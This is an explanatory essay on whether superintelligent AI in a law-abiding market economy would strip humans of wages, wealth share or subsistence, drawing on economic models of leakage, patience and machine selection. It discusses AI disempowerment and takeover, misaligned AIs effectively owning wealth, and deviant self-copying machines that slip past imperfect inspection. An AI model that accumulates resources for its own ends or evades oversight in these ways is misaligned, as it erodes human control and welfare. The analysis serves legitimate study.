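# Whether superintelligent AI would outcompete humans in a competitive economy based on private property

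## What the question asks, and how people get a living in a market economy

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all economically useful tasks. Economists, philosophers and writers on AI safety disagree about what would happen to people if such systems worked and traded in an ordinary market economy and everybody, machines included, kept to the law. The question is whether humans would still end up poor, or comfortable but marginal, merely because machines did everything better and for less. A reader on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI rights for human safety*, a proposal to give AI systems certain legal rights, asked whether capable AIs with property rights would not "pretty soon and pretty inevitably own all of the property". The reader's question combines several issues, since a person can own far less than someone else and still own enough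 to live on.

### Three meanings of "outcompete"

Loss of wages means that human work no longer earns enough to live on. Loss of share means that the fraction of all wealth owned by humans falls towards zero, though they may still grow richer in absolute terms. Loss of subsistence means that humans can no longer afford the resources they need to live, or that someone deprives them of those resources. Much of the disagreement in this literature arises because one writer asserts one of these outcomes and another denies a different one.

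Wages can collapse even if humans keep their share of the capital. The economist Robin Hanson showed this in an early growth model, *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001), in which machines take over human jobs as computers get cheaper. With parameter values that he regarded as conservative, growth in world output rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, so output doubles about every eighteen months. Wages fall as fast as the price of computers, quite possibly below the cost of the food a human needs. Income per human can still rise quickly if humans keep a constant fraction of the capital, but nothing in the model explains why they would.

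Humans' share of the economy can also collapse while they still have enough to live on. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) thinks this is the likely course of a peaceful transition, with almost everyone living in great abundance as the human share shrinks towards nothing. Suppose humans begin with 99% of all wealth, growing at 5% a year, and AIs begin with the other 1%, growing at 20%. After fifty years, humans are more than eleven times as rich as they were, but they own only about a ninth of the total.

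*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this condition relative disempowerment. It reserves "absolute disempowerment" for a world in which people struggle to meet basic needs inside an economy that looks wealthy. Rising prices for scarce things could move a society from the first condition to the second. People whose wealth grows elevenfold can still afford less land and energy than before if AIs bid up the prices twentyfold. The economist Anton Korinek expects a similar outcome if nobody takes corrective action. In an interview article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, he describes humans and intelligent machines as two kinds of entity that supply labour and consume resources, such as food for humans and electricity for machines. In his account, the more productive kind commands a growing share of scarce resources, and most humans fall below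 subsistence.

The labour share, which is the part of a year's output paid as wages, can also cause confusion because it can fall to almost nothing without any of the three losses taking place. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek treat output growth, wage growth and the labour share as separate outcomes. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* points out that a small share of an enormous output can still be a high wage, provided that machines are somewhat imperfect substitutes for workers.

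### Losing share and losing control

People who worry about loss of share are often actually worried about who decides what happens. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) provides three terms for keeping these concerns apart: domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans; incapacitation, in which humans lose the capacity to build flourishing lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

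These rest on an older distinction between power-over (getting people to do what they otherwise would not) and power-to (being able to do a wide range of things). When one party dominates another, the other loses something, but a party can gain power-to without anyone else losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients gain too. Money is mostly power-to, so AIs becoming enormously wealthy would not by itself make humans powerless. An argument for that conclusion needs a further premise, such as that the AIs' gains use up a limited stock of resources, or that the AIs spend their wealth on acquiring power over people.

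Bales gives a case in which people keep good lives and lose their say. Humanity retains most of the Earth's resources, AIs control the rest of the Milky Way, and they build a galactic civilisation there in which humans have no voice. Nobody goes hungry. Whether that deserves the name "disempowerment" Bales leaves partly open, because the answer depends on how bad one thinks it is. (The paper is about AI systems that actively seize power, and Bales remarks that the argument gets more complicated when they get their way by trade. His terms carry over to a law-abiding economy better than his conclusions do.)

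People can also lose control of what they still own. Beren observes that shareholders have little control over the managers of their firms, because the managers know the business far better and care about it more. Someone with an index fund, for example, owns a small part of hundreds of companies but directs none of them. If AIs that think faster than any human overseer replaced the managers, humanity might own nearly everything on paper but control very little of it. Conversely, Beren allows that human political power on Earth could outlast human economic power and keep a good deal of wealth flowing to people.

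### How people get a living

The question concerns the familiar market economy, in which people and firms own things privately and exchange them by contract, competition among buyers and sellers sets prices, and a state enforces ownership and contracts. A firm will hire another worker as long as that worker adds more to its income than the wage costs, and rival firms bid the wage up to about the amount the worker adds. If a machine can do the same job for less, firms will pay a worker no more than the machine costs. The worker's needs, such as food, play no part in setting the wage.

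For most of modern history that omission has been tolerable, because firms needed people. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a cup of coffee. A customer can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas help supply it, nearly all of them working for their own benefit. The economy looks helpful to consumers because they have money, and they have money mainly because they can do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. If that work disappeared, this cycle of earning and spending would break down unless people received money by another route.

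Besides wages, people live on income from capital and on transfers. Capital means everything productive other than human work, including machines, buildings, chips, software, and AI systems that someone owns. Its owners receive dividends, interest, rent and profit. Transfers are what people receive without selling anything, such as state pensions, benefits, family support and charity. An argument that AI would leave humans destitute has to show that none of these three sources would support them, not just that wages would fall to zero.

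Capital is owned so unequally that talking about "humans" as a group can mislead. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, collect figures for the United States using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares as of 2022. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest 50%, and Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost uniquely ill suited to profit from automation. So humans as a group could keep all their shares while a large minority of individuals lost their living.

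Those people would depend on transfers. The sums need not be large relative to a superintelligent economy. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi, who is scornful of most optimism on this subject, grants that a very small tax could keep every living human in luxury if people stayed in control and could enforce it. Whether those conditions would hold is in doubt. Capital and transfers also depend partly on wages, because people acquire capital by saving out of wages and states collect much of their revenue from workers. Losing wages would therefore weaken the other two sources just as people began to rely on them.

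Whether wages would fall in the first place depends on how capital and labour combine. Capital is a complement to labour if piling it up makes each worker more valuable, and a substitute if piling it up replaces workers. Trammell and Patel explain the difference with hammers: a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, but hands become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. Hanson's simplest model has both relations in it. Output is

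Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ,

where A is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers, K is all other ordinary capital and L is labour. More M or K raises the value of an hour of work. But Hanson also sets L = H + U, human labour plus the labour of machines intelligent enough to do human jobs. An extra unit of U has exactly the effect on wages that an extra human worker would have, and the machine population can grow as fast as anyone cares to build it. The whole of the bad news for workers sits in that plus sign, which says that the two kinds of labour are perfectly interchangeable.

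### Tools, agents and owners

If machines do the work, it matters a great deal who gets the pay. An AI system may be a tool that a person or firm owns, like a lathe, and the owner keeps whatever it earns. It may be an agent that manages wealth for a human, picking the investments or running the company while the person keeps legal title. Or it may be an AI owner, which holds wealth, in law or in practice, for its own purposes.

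To own property legally, an AI would need legal personhood, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts and sue in one's own name. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs roughly the private-law rights that corporations have. An AI might own property in practice without any new statute if it ran a fund whose human beneficiaries could no longer understand or overrule it. Hanson's model gives the same results whether machine workers are owned or autonomous. Whoever pays to create a machine worker has to get the money back, and can do so by owning the machine or by lending to an autonomous one that repays the debt from its wages.

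The difference matters a great deal for the question of share, though. If every AI is a tool, humans can lose wealth only to each other, because nobody else can own it. Trammell and Patel describe such a world, in which nearly everything ends up with those who were richest at the transition or their heirs, particularly those who save most. thezvi objects that they tacitly assume humans remain the main holders of capital, and argues that AIs would end up with all of it if the law let them hold any. Beren reaches a similar result even when humans own everything at the start, through leakage, the part of the return on human-owned wealth that ends up owned by AIs. But Beren also concedes that there is little direct economic incentive to build independent AIs when obedient ones would do, and expects independent AIs to come from mistakes, malice, or a gradual increase in autonomy.

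Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its owners or users intend. An AI that manages property for people hands over the earnings if it is aligned. If it is misaligned and free to act as it chooses, it is effectively the owner. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the term to whole economies and states, which are aligned to the degree that they give humans what they want. They argue that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough to keep economies and states aligned.

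### The argument in four premises

The worry dates back at least to 1821, when Ricardo considered what machines that directly replace labour might do to wages. Keynes and Leontief each forecast that machines would take over most human work, and Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that AI would soon replace all of it. Hanson's paper gave the idea a formal growth model. The argument about ownership later reached a wider public through Beren's essay in 2024, the paper by Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, and then Trammell and Patel's essay, which drew many replies around the new year. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, addressed that essay's claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that only a global tax on capital can contain inequality. Later in the year, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticised the mechanisms assumed in scenarios of gradual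 disempowerment, and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treated the problem as one of natural selection and examined when behaviour that benefits humans would survive among competing lines of AI.

Stripped down, the argument that humans would lose goes like this:

1. AIs do all work better and more cheaply than humans.
2. AIs, or firms run by AIs, therefore earn more than humans do and reinvest more of it.
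3. Markets pass wealth to whoever earns and reinvests most.
4. Nothing returns the gains to humans.

Premise 1 alone implies at most a loss of wages, and it may not imply even that. Loss of share requires premises 2 and 3 and at least some AI owners. Loss of subsistence also requires premise 4, and prices for food, land and energy that rise beyond what humans can afford with their savings.

Economists who expect human work to keep its value argue against premise 1 or the step from it to lower wages. *What about the horses* holds that engines were perfect substitutes for horses but AIs are not perfect substitutes for people, and that people, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive. Others appeal to comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less to make it than other producers do, which is possible even for a producer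 who is worse at making everything.

Premise 2 fails if humans can invest as well as any machine. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an essay in which everyone has roughly equally good AI investment advisers and so earns the same return. Existing fortunes then all grow at the same rate, and nobody's share of wealth changes. That would be grim for people who start with nothing, but machines would not overtake humans.

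Trammell and Patel reject premise 4, at least as a prediction about what governments must allow. They think taxes on capital could hold inequality down as long as democracy lasts and countries cooperate, though they openly worry about whether countries will cooperate.

Premise 3 assumes that the market and its rules persist. *On owning galaxies* argues that they may not, because superintelligent AIs might respect property among themselves but feel no obligation towards human claims. Humans could then lose everything without being outcompeted. In *The case for AI property rights*, guive argues instead that humans may become pure rentiers, living entirely off what they own, and that their property would stay safe because any AI that helped to confiscate it would have reason to fear for its own.

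## The case that AIs would come to own most wealth without breaking any law

Beren argues in a 2024 essay that humans would lose their position as owners through ordinary business, even if they owned every share, building and data centre on the day machines took over the work. In this scenario, nobody steals, and courts enforce contracts for humans and machines alike. Many people find the scenario reassuring because humans could then live comfortably on income from their property.

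### Why owning everything at the start may not be enough

Before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, and no amount of money could make it yield fifty times as much. Factories, canals and railways were riskier, but they returned far more, and their owners could build more of them. Industrialists who started with little therefore overtook the landowners, who had held nearly all the wealth. Beren expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, such as computing power, AI systems themselves, and others that nobody can yet name. The owners of today's capital would have to move their wealth into these early enough, at some cost, and without understanding them well.

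Beren argues that buying a little of everything may not protect human owners, because in an economic upheaval most of the growth happens in new firms, while an index fund mostly holds old ones. Even in Silicon Valley, no fund owns a share in every start-up. The best new firms may also need hardly any outside money, just as a mill owner who starts with one small loan and reinvests the profits never has to sell a share to the local landlord.

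The podcaster Patel makes a similar point in an interview with Trammell and Alex Imas, who directs work on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. Patel argues that the Rockefellers' heirs do not own everything by now because a very small part of the economy of a century ago accounts for most of the value created since, so a fortune that missed that part stagnated. Index funds may have solved this problem for a few decades, but he suspects that they stopped doing so about five years ago, as the gains moved into private companies that ordinary savers have trouble investing in.

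The most original part of Beren's case is leakage, the argument that AIs would acquire capital even if humans had a monopoly on it. Suppose an AI firm wants to borrow from a human lender to build a new kind of plant. The AI expects a return of 40%. The lender can see only that such ventures return somewhere between 5% and 45%, and charges 20%. The AI keeps the other 20 points, and now it has capital of its own. To prevent this, the lender would have to charge every borrower exactly the most that borrower could pay, which economists call perfect price discrimination. Beren thinks feudal landlords came close because harvests were predictable and one tenant was much like another. Returns in a new industry are hard to predict almost by definition, so lenders could not set their rates that precisely.

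Fast growth dilutes the original owners. If 1% of the new value from one round of investment goes to newcomers, they join the investors in the next round, and the original owners' share shrinks geometrically. Faster growth makes the rounds come sooner. Beren guesses that incumbents today capture less than half of new value, but he offers no measurement.

The last mechanism is that shareholders have weak control over managers, and in practice can do little more than stop the worst abuses. Beren concludes that humans might pass the point of no return long before AIs owned more than humans did.

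He still expects abundance for nearly everyone during the transition, which would take decades or centuries, but he leaves open whether AIs might price humans out of energy and other essentials in the longer run.

The argument is weaker if the AIs that work for humans are capable and loyal. An eighteenth-century duke could not hire industrialists who were as able as his rivals and wholly devoted to enriching him, but aligned AIs could fill that role for humans. They would find new kinds of capital, assess loans to unfamiliar new plants and monitor managers. Humans would then keep most of the wealth they would otherwise lose. So Beren's case holds only if alignment is imperfect or if aligned AIs have some disadvantage that independent ones do not.

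### How good is the comparison with the aristocracy?

Beren's main evidence is the decline of the landed aristocracy. Aristocrats owned the capital and ran the governments at a time when industry needed a lot of investment, yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, even in countries that had no revolution.

Landowners declined slowly in Britain, which industrialised first. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found in *Men of Property* (1981) that they still made up more than half of the very richest people in the country until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. Industry needed land, and many aristocrats had coal under their estates or owned the fields that cities were spreading across. From the 1870s cheap American grain cut farm rents, which was competition of the kind Beren describes. But death duties also helped to break up the great estates, and in much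 of Europe revolution and land reform did more to end landowners' dominance than industrialists did.

This evidence supports the claim that landowners lost share, but more slowly than the essay suggests, and politics caused much of the loss. Many of the heirs are still rich, and Beren himself remarks that a minor landowner today probably lives better than a powerful lord did. The evidence also helps the human side, because landowners benefited from industrial growth for as long as they still owned land that the growing industries wanted.

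### How fast would the human share fall?

A small model helps here. It is an illustration, with made-up numbers. All wealth earns the same return g, and its owners reinvest everything. A fraction l of the return on human wealth leaks to AI owners. A fraction m of the return on AI wealth flows back to humans, as rent, wages, interest or tax. If h is the human share of all wealth, then

dh/dt = g[m(1 − h) − lh].

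If m = 0, nothing flows back, and the human share halves after every 1/l doublings of total wealth. That is 100 doublings at 1% leakage, ten at 10%, and two at 50%. The growth rate g affects only how many years each doubling takes.

A hundred doublings is an enormous amount of growth. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Sun puts out roughly 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which is 44 doublings more. If wealth grew only in step with energy use, then at 1% leakage humans would still own almost three quarters of an economy that used the Sun's entire output. At 10% they would own less than 5% of it. Wealth can grow faster than energy use, so the human share could fall further. Whether humans would lose nearly everything therefore depends on the rate of leakage, which nobody has measured, and not just on whether some leakage is inevitable.

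Beren's guess that incumbents capture less than half of new value is not an estimate of l, because l counts only the value that goes to AIs. Most of the new value that incumbents don't capture today goes to other humans, such as founders and early employees. If half of new value went to newcomers and a tenth of the newcomers were AIs, l would be 5%, and the human share would halve every twenty doublings.

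If some wealth flows back from AI owners to humans, so that m is above zero, the human share stops falling when it reaches m/(l + m). If l is 10% and m is 5%, humans end up with a third of everything and keep it. Even if m is only 0.1%, they keep about 1%, which could be a huge sum. Beren writes that incumbents cannot keep control of a growing economy unless they capture all of the new value. In this model, humans need to capture all of it only if they are to keep everything. Their share dwindles to nothing only if there is leakage and AI owners never pay humans anything. Taxes are the most obvious way to make sure AI owners pay them something.

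The model also assumes that human and AI wealth grow at the same rate, but people spend some of their wealth on necessities like food and on pleasures like holidays. Suppose instead that human wealth grows at a continuous 20% a year and AI-owned wealth at 25%. This could happen because AIs invest better, or because everybody earns 25% and humans spend a fifth of their returns. thezvi expects AIs to invest better, arguing that the best returns would go to whichever AIs somebody had directly or indirectly instructed to seek them. Whether measured returns differ in this way is a separate question.

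Humans begin with 99% of wealth, and AI wealth equals human wealth after ln(99)/0.05 years, or about 92. By then human wealth has grown by a factor of 99^4, or about 96 million. With this starting split, the date depends only on the gap between the two growth rates. If human wealth grew at 5% and AI wealth at 10%, the two would become equal in the same year, but humans would be only 99 times richer than at the start.

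People who are 96 million times as rich as their great-grandparents need not worry about affording anything that factories make. But they could still afford less land than their ancestors could, because more wealth does not produce more land. Suppose the price of land rises in proportion to total wealth, because AIs want it too. Total wealth has grown about 190 million times over those 92 years, so all human wealth combined buys half as much land as it would have at the start. After another 92 years, humans are about nine quadrillion times as rich as at the start, and their combined wealth buys 1% as much land.

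The danger is to people who have to compete with AIs to buy or rent something that both need and neither can make. People who already own the land they live on, and keep it, are not hurt. The competition also matters little if AIs would rather be elsewhere, such as in orbit, or if they find more energy as fast as they use it.

### Humans and machines as rivals for land and energy

Textbook economics treats people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, treats both as agents that work and absorb resources. Under the paper's definition, a computer system must sense its surroundings and act on them by itself in pursuit of a goal to count as an agent, but it does not have to be conscious.

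Korinek divides the output in the American national accounts between humans and machines. In mid-2018, at annual rates, humans absorbed $13.9 trillion as consumption and machines absorbed $3.6 trillion as investment, while the two shared another $3.5 trillion of government spending. The division is rough. Korinek notes that the total leaves out most spending on intelligent machines, because it counts as a business expense. The machines' share also includes new houses, which count as investment but are surely for humans.

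The mathematics is simplest as Korinek set it out in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). Output is

Y = T^α · (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α),

where T is a fixed stock of something like land or energy, L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. Each human needs an amount s_h to survive and replace itself, and each machine needs s_m. A population that absorbs more than this per head grows, and one that absorbs less shrinks, as in Malthus's account of human numbers.

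Because T is fixed, each additional worker, human or machine, adds less output than the last. If machines receive only what they add to output, their numbers rise until the last one adds just enough to cover its upkeep. The plus sign makes human and machine labour interchangeable, as in Hanson's model, so the human wage settles at s_m · A_h/A_m, the upkeep of enough machinery to do one person's job. If a machine costs as much to maintain as a human and does a hundred times the work, the wage is 1% of what a human needs to live.

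The rest of output is rent on T, which goes to whoever owns T. Consider two extreme cases that have the same technology and differ only in who owns this land. In the first, humans own all of it and collect the whole rent on top of their tiny wages. Once machines are productive enough to cover their own upkeep, more humans can live this way than if there were no machines. Korinek says this case could mean either that humans own the machines or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". In the second case, the machines own the land, humans have only their wages, and the human population shrinks.

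Korinek's general result is that if machine productivity keeps growing, human wages and the human population both go to zero, with three exceptions. Humans survive if AIs have no property rights, so humans keep the rents; if AIs have no use for the scarce inputs that go into human consumption; or if human labour is essential to making something AIs cannot do without. Most people who reject the pessimistic conclusion expect one of these exceptions to hold.

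If humans own T at the beginning, it is not obvious how machines would get it. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, names some ways that respect property rights: AIs may start with an endowment, or accumulate resources because they are more productive or more patient. He also mentions AIs taking resources by brute force and using superior intelligence to extract rents, but those lie outside the market and the argument does not depend on them.

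*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, which Korinek wrote with the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, supposes that humans do not or cannot assert ownership over very intelligent machines, much as a two-year-old could not effectively own adults. (Korinek and Stiglitz ask the reader for "a certain suspension of disbelief".) At first, people whose skills are of little use in the new economy lose income, but humanity as a whole gains, because AIs want silicon, which people do not consume, and trade with AIs makes human goods cheap. As the machines multiply, they begin to compete with people for land and energy, whose prices rise beyond what people can pay out of their limited incomes. The human population could then fall without starvation, because many couples would decide that they cannot afford the space and schooling for two children.

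Humans who start out owning some of the land could avoid all this by keeping it. Korinek and Stiglitz think these owners would be tempted to sell, because AIs could earn more from the land and so would outbid human buyers, and because humans may be less patient. They therefore suggest forbidding such sales, which would create a sort of human "reservation" in a world run by AIs. For energy, which is used up when consumed, the equivalent would be a permanent right to a certain flow. The proposal is surprising from two economists, since each sale would be voluntary and would look like a good deal to the seller. The harm would fall on the seller's descendants, who would inherit only what was left of the proceeds.

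### Why patient owners end up with the capital

The idea that patience determines who owns wealth predates AI. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, conjectured that if some families discount the future more heavily than others, the most patient will eventually hold all the capital and the rest will live at subsistence. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for an economy in which households differ in patience and cannot borrow.

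While the interest rate is high, everyone saves. As capital accumulates, the rate falls until it no longer compensates the less patient households for waiting, and they start to spend what they have. The most patient household keeps buying capital, and the economy settles when the interest rate equals that household's own rate of impatience. By then everyone else has run out of capital. In Becker's economy the others can still live on their wages, but if they earned Korinek's wage instead, they would have very little.

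A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose an owner has no wages and gets the same satisfaction from each 1% rise in consumption, however rich they are. They will then spend a fixed fraction of their wealth every year. If humans spend 4% and AI owners spend 1%, both hold identical investments, and neither loses wealth in any other way, AIs that begin with 1% of all wealth will own more than humans after about 150 years.

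The extreme result depends somewhat on the model's assumptions. When households make decisions in separate periods, economists have found cyclical equilibria in which impatient households do not stay without capital forever, though Ramsey's conjecture holds in its strong form if time is continuous. If people become less patient as they consume more, holdings can settle at a stable distribution in which everybody owns something. The theory also treats households as immortal and their patience as fixed, whereas humans can bind themselves to save. A family trust that may spend only 1% of its assets a year is as patient as any AI, provided the spending limit is legally enforceable.

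Patience is one trait that markets reward, and accurate beliefs are another. Alvaro Sandroni, in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), and Lawrence Blume and David Easley, in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), studied the "market selection" of traders by their beliefs. In Blume and Easley's setting a trader's survival depends on the quantity

log β − I,

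where β measures patience and I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. Traders with a lower score than somebody else eventually vanish. Take a person who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time and bets on it once a year against somebody who knows better. For that person I is about 0.02, so the mistake costs roughly as much as spending another 2% of their wealth every year. Superintelligent traders would presumably make fewer such mistakes than humans do.

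These theorems need strong assumptions. Markets must be complete, meaning that traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event and can borrow against all their future income. Blume and Easley show that when markets are incomplete, people with wrong beliefs may survive or even win. For instance, someone who is wildly optimistic about future returns may save a great deal. Their main result also assumes that total output stays within fixed limits, which fits an AI boom poorly.

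Humans could also protect themselves more simply, by making no bets and holding a share of the whole market. They would then earn the average return, and cleverer traders would gain nothing at their expense. But this works only if the whole market is for sale, which Beren and Patel doubt.

### Owners who never have enough

In a growing economy one more trait matters, which is how quickly an owner gets tired of having more. A standard formula makes an owner's consumption, and in the long run their wealth, grow at the rate

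(r − ρ)/γ,

where r is the return on capital and ρ is impatience. The last term, γ, measures satiation: it is the percentage by which the value of an additional purchase falls when consumption rises by 1%. Take a return of 20% and an impatience of 2% for everybody. An owner with γ = 2 grows at 9% a year, and one with γ = 1 grows at 18%. If owners of the second kind start with 1% of wealth, they draw level in about 51 years without being any cleverer or more patient.

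Trammell makes the same point without the algebra in the interview with Patel. Some people would soon have all the goods they want, while others are excited by exploring the universe or "turning their head into a galaxy brain". The second group rationally saves more and owns most of the wealth in the long run. Their wants then largely determine what the economy produces. Patel thinks evolution among AIs, or among firms that use them, would push toward the same outcome even if no AI tried to harm anyone, because agents that save and grow become more common than those that do not.

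Imas doubts that people are like this. He says that most preferences have diminishing returns, and that people who accumulate fortunes usually want their peers' admiration, so they eventually spend money on things like libraries. He adds that if most owners had enough, the return on capital would fall, and even greedy people would have less reason to save. He grants that someone who intrinsically likes accumulating wealth would behave as Patel describes. When asked to suppose that a few exceptions were enough, he replies that he has nothing to say about that.

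The exceptions already exist, according to Trammell. Patel's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who could turn his Meta shares into dividends and spend them, but would rather let the company build data centres. People like this have not taken over the economy so far because they die, and then their children squander the money or their foundations give it away. Trammell calls these events dissipation shocks. An AI that owns wealth need not die. A very rich human with access to much better medicine might not die either, and a trust might keep its founder's wealth intact if an AI manages it strictly according to the founder's wishes. The winners might then be a small number of dead or immortal humans rather than AIs, but ordinary people would be in much the same position.

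An owner can behave like this without valuing money for its own sake. Trammell mentions people who must outspend their rivals to gain religious or political influence, and utilitarians, who might want unlimited resources to create more happy beings. In the 2019 talk, Korinek relies on the claim that a sufficiently intelligent entity will gather resources whatever its final goal, because resources help with nearly every goal. But the usefulness of resources does little to show how many AIs would be free to gather them for their own goals. An AI that follows a human's instructions would accumulate only as much as that human asked for.

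Patel's extreme example is the von Neumann probe, a machine that travels to another star and builds copies of itself there. Each solar system is valuable to the probe because it leads to more solar systems, so the probe never has enough. Trammell says that a probe that owns itself would choose between spending a little more on another probe and a little more on a ballerina, and would not value the ballerina very much. Yet he thinks labour's share of income, as economists usually count it, could still be high in a world full of probes.

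## The case that competition favours machines that serve machines

Humans can lose their wealth through leakage and patience only if some AIs own wealth to begin with. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) drops that condition. It describes an economy in which humans own every firm and all the electricity, machines own nothing, and everybody keeps to their contracts. Human consumption can still fall to zero.

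### Machines that copy themselves

The model has two inputs, hardware and electricity. The supply of electricity is fixed, and hardware lasts for one round of production and then needs replacing. Firms can turn their output into new hardware or into consumption goods, one for one. If H is the amount of hardware and the electricity supply is 1, people consume

C = F(H, 1) − H,

where F is total output and the H subtracted is what it takes to replace the hardware. More hardware raises output, but by less each time, because more machines have to share the same electricity. People consume the most when the last unit of hardware adds just enough output to replace itself.

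Humans decide how much electricity each machine gets, and software splits the machine's output. Software of type h turns the first h units into new hardware and the rest into goods for people. It installs a copy of itself on all the hardware it builds. The best type is h = 1, which replaces itself exactly and leaves everything else for people. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine with its usual ration of electricity makes three units a year. A machine of type 1 then builds one new machine and supplies two units of goods.

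Suppose a small copying error produces a machine with h = 1.05. It supplies 1.95 units of goods, a change few owners would notice, and its descendants multiply by 5% each generation while the ordinary machines only replace themselves. If nobody treats the two kinds differently, a type that begins as one machine in a million will match the ordinary machines in number after about 283 generations. The extra machines also need electricity, so each machine's ration shrinks. Eventually each machine receives just enough power to build its own replacement, with nothing left over for people.

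Prices might prevent this. If buyers can read the software perfectly, different types can sell at different prices, and Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome can then be stable. In their proof, machines with h above 1 sell for nothing. A firm that finds itself with one would have to pay for electricity to build copies that earn nothing before it got any goods to sell, so it leaves the machine unplugged. (Transparency makes such prices possible but doesn't guarantee them. If greedy machines fetched the same price as ordinary ones, firms would not mind which they built, and the greedy type would spread in full view.)

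At the other extreme, buyers know nothing about the software and all machines sell at one price. Any type with h above 1 then spreads. The only stable equilibrium has zero consumption, and in it machines and electricity are both worthless.

### Why prices fail when inspection is nearly perfect

Real buyers would be somewhere in between. In the paper's third case, a buyer sees a reading of how many new machines the seller's machine has built, and the reading is off by a random error X that lies between −a and a. If a is 0.1, an ordinary machine gives readings from 0.9 to 1.1, and buyers treat everything in that range as ordinary. Only a reading outside it gives a deviant away. Suppose that people react as harshly as possible and destroy all the offspring of any machine that they catch this way. The deviant type still multiplies in each generation by

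h · G(1 + a − h),

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. The first factor is the number of copies, and the second is the chance that they escape detection. At h = 1 the product is exactly 1. As h rises, the product changes at the rate

G(1 + a − h) − h · g(1 + a − h),

where g is the density of the errors, meaning how common errors of a given size are. The first term is the gain from building more copies, and the second is the loss from a greater risk of detection. Close to h = 1 the first term is 1 and the second is nearly zero, because a machine that deviates only slightly gets caught only if the error happens to be almost as large as it can be, and such errors are extremely rare.

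In an invented example, the frequency of errors falls linearly with their size, reaching zero at 0.1 in either direction. A machine with h = 1.01 builds 1% more copies than an ordinary one and gets caught 0.5% of the time, so its type grows by about half a per cent per generation. A machine with h = 1.05 builds 5% more copies but gets caught 12.5% of the time, so its type dies out. Better inspection reduces the size of the deviations that can spread, but some can always spread. Ely and Szentes conclude that under any imperfection, the only stable equilibrium is the one in which machines build only machines and humans consume nothing.

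### Does the result survive small changes to the model?

The theorem doesn't include a speed, but one can be calculated from the formula. In the tapering example, the most successful deviation would need about 2,800 generations to grow from one machine in a million to half of the total. If inspection were ten times as accurate, the deviation would need about 276,000. Going through 2,800 generations would take millennia for factory machinery that lasts a year or more, which would give people time to notice, but only about four months for software that builds its successor every hour.

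Ely and Szentes also assume that each machine passes on its own software, including any errors. They do not consider what happens if every new machine gets its software from a master copy that somebody has checked. A machine with h = 1.05 would then build 1.05 ordinary machines without passing on its error. Checking that two files are identical is easy and almost perfectly reliable. But firms also replace the master copy with new versions, and if AI systems help to build these, a system's tendencies could pass into its successor without any copying error. Inspectors would again have to rely on imperfect signs, though they would have far fewer items to inspect.

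Owners might also scrap whole lines of machines. The paper's bound already has people destroy all of a detected machine's offspring, so to do better they would have to reach its cousins, and for that they would need records of descent. A machine with h = 1.001 gives itself away about once in 20,000 readings in the tapering example. If owners then scrapped every machine descended from the original copying error, they would usually catch the line when it had only about twenty members. (This is an extension of the model, and it fails if the machines can influence the readings.)

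In the model, inspectors always catch a machine with h above 1 + 2a, but small deviations are enough to undermine the efficient outcome. These are hard to see only while the deviant machines are rare. Once they became common, people would notice too many machines and too few goods, and could wipe the hardware and reinstall the original software. The model excludes this remedy by assuming that humans can switch machines off but cannot rewrite them. Scrapping surplus machines at random would not help, because the greedy type would make up a growing share of those that remained.

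The claim about "any imperfection" also depends on the probability of errors tapering off as they get larger. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 are equally likely, even a slight deviation carries a substantial risk of detection, and destroying the offspring of detected machines is enough to drive the deviants out. The proof excludes this case by assuming that g is continuous.

Even with errors that taper off, owners could protect themselves by acting on weaker evidence. In the same example, they could scrap the half per cent of machines with the highest readings, although nearly all of those are harmless. No greedier type could then gain ground, because the added risk of being scrapped would at least offset each extra copy it made. Firms in the model have no reason to do this, because each would bear the whole cost of scrapping a machine that is almost certainly fine, while the benefit would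 go to everyone, generations later. The failure therefore resembles pollution, which firms also neglect when left to themselves and which governments know how to regulate, at least in principle. The paper shows that prices alone may not keep machines working for people, even under assumptions that favour the market, but it gives much less reason to expect that people would rely on prices alone.

### Natural selection or domestication?

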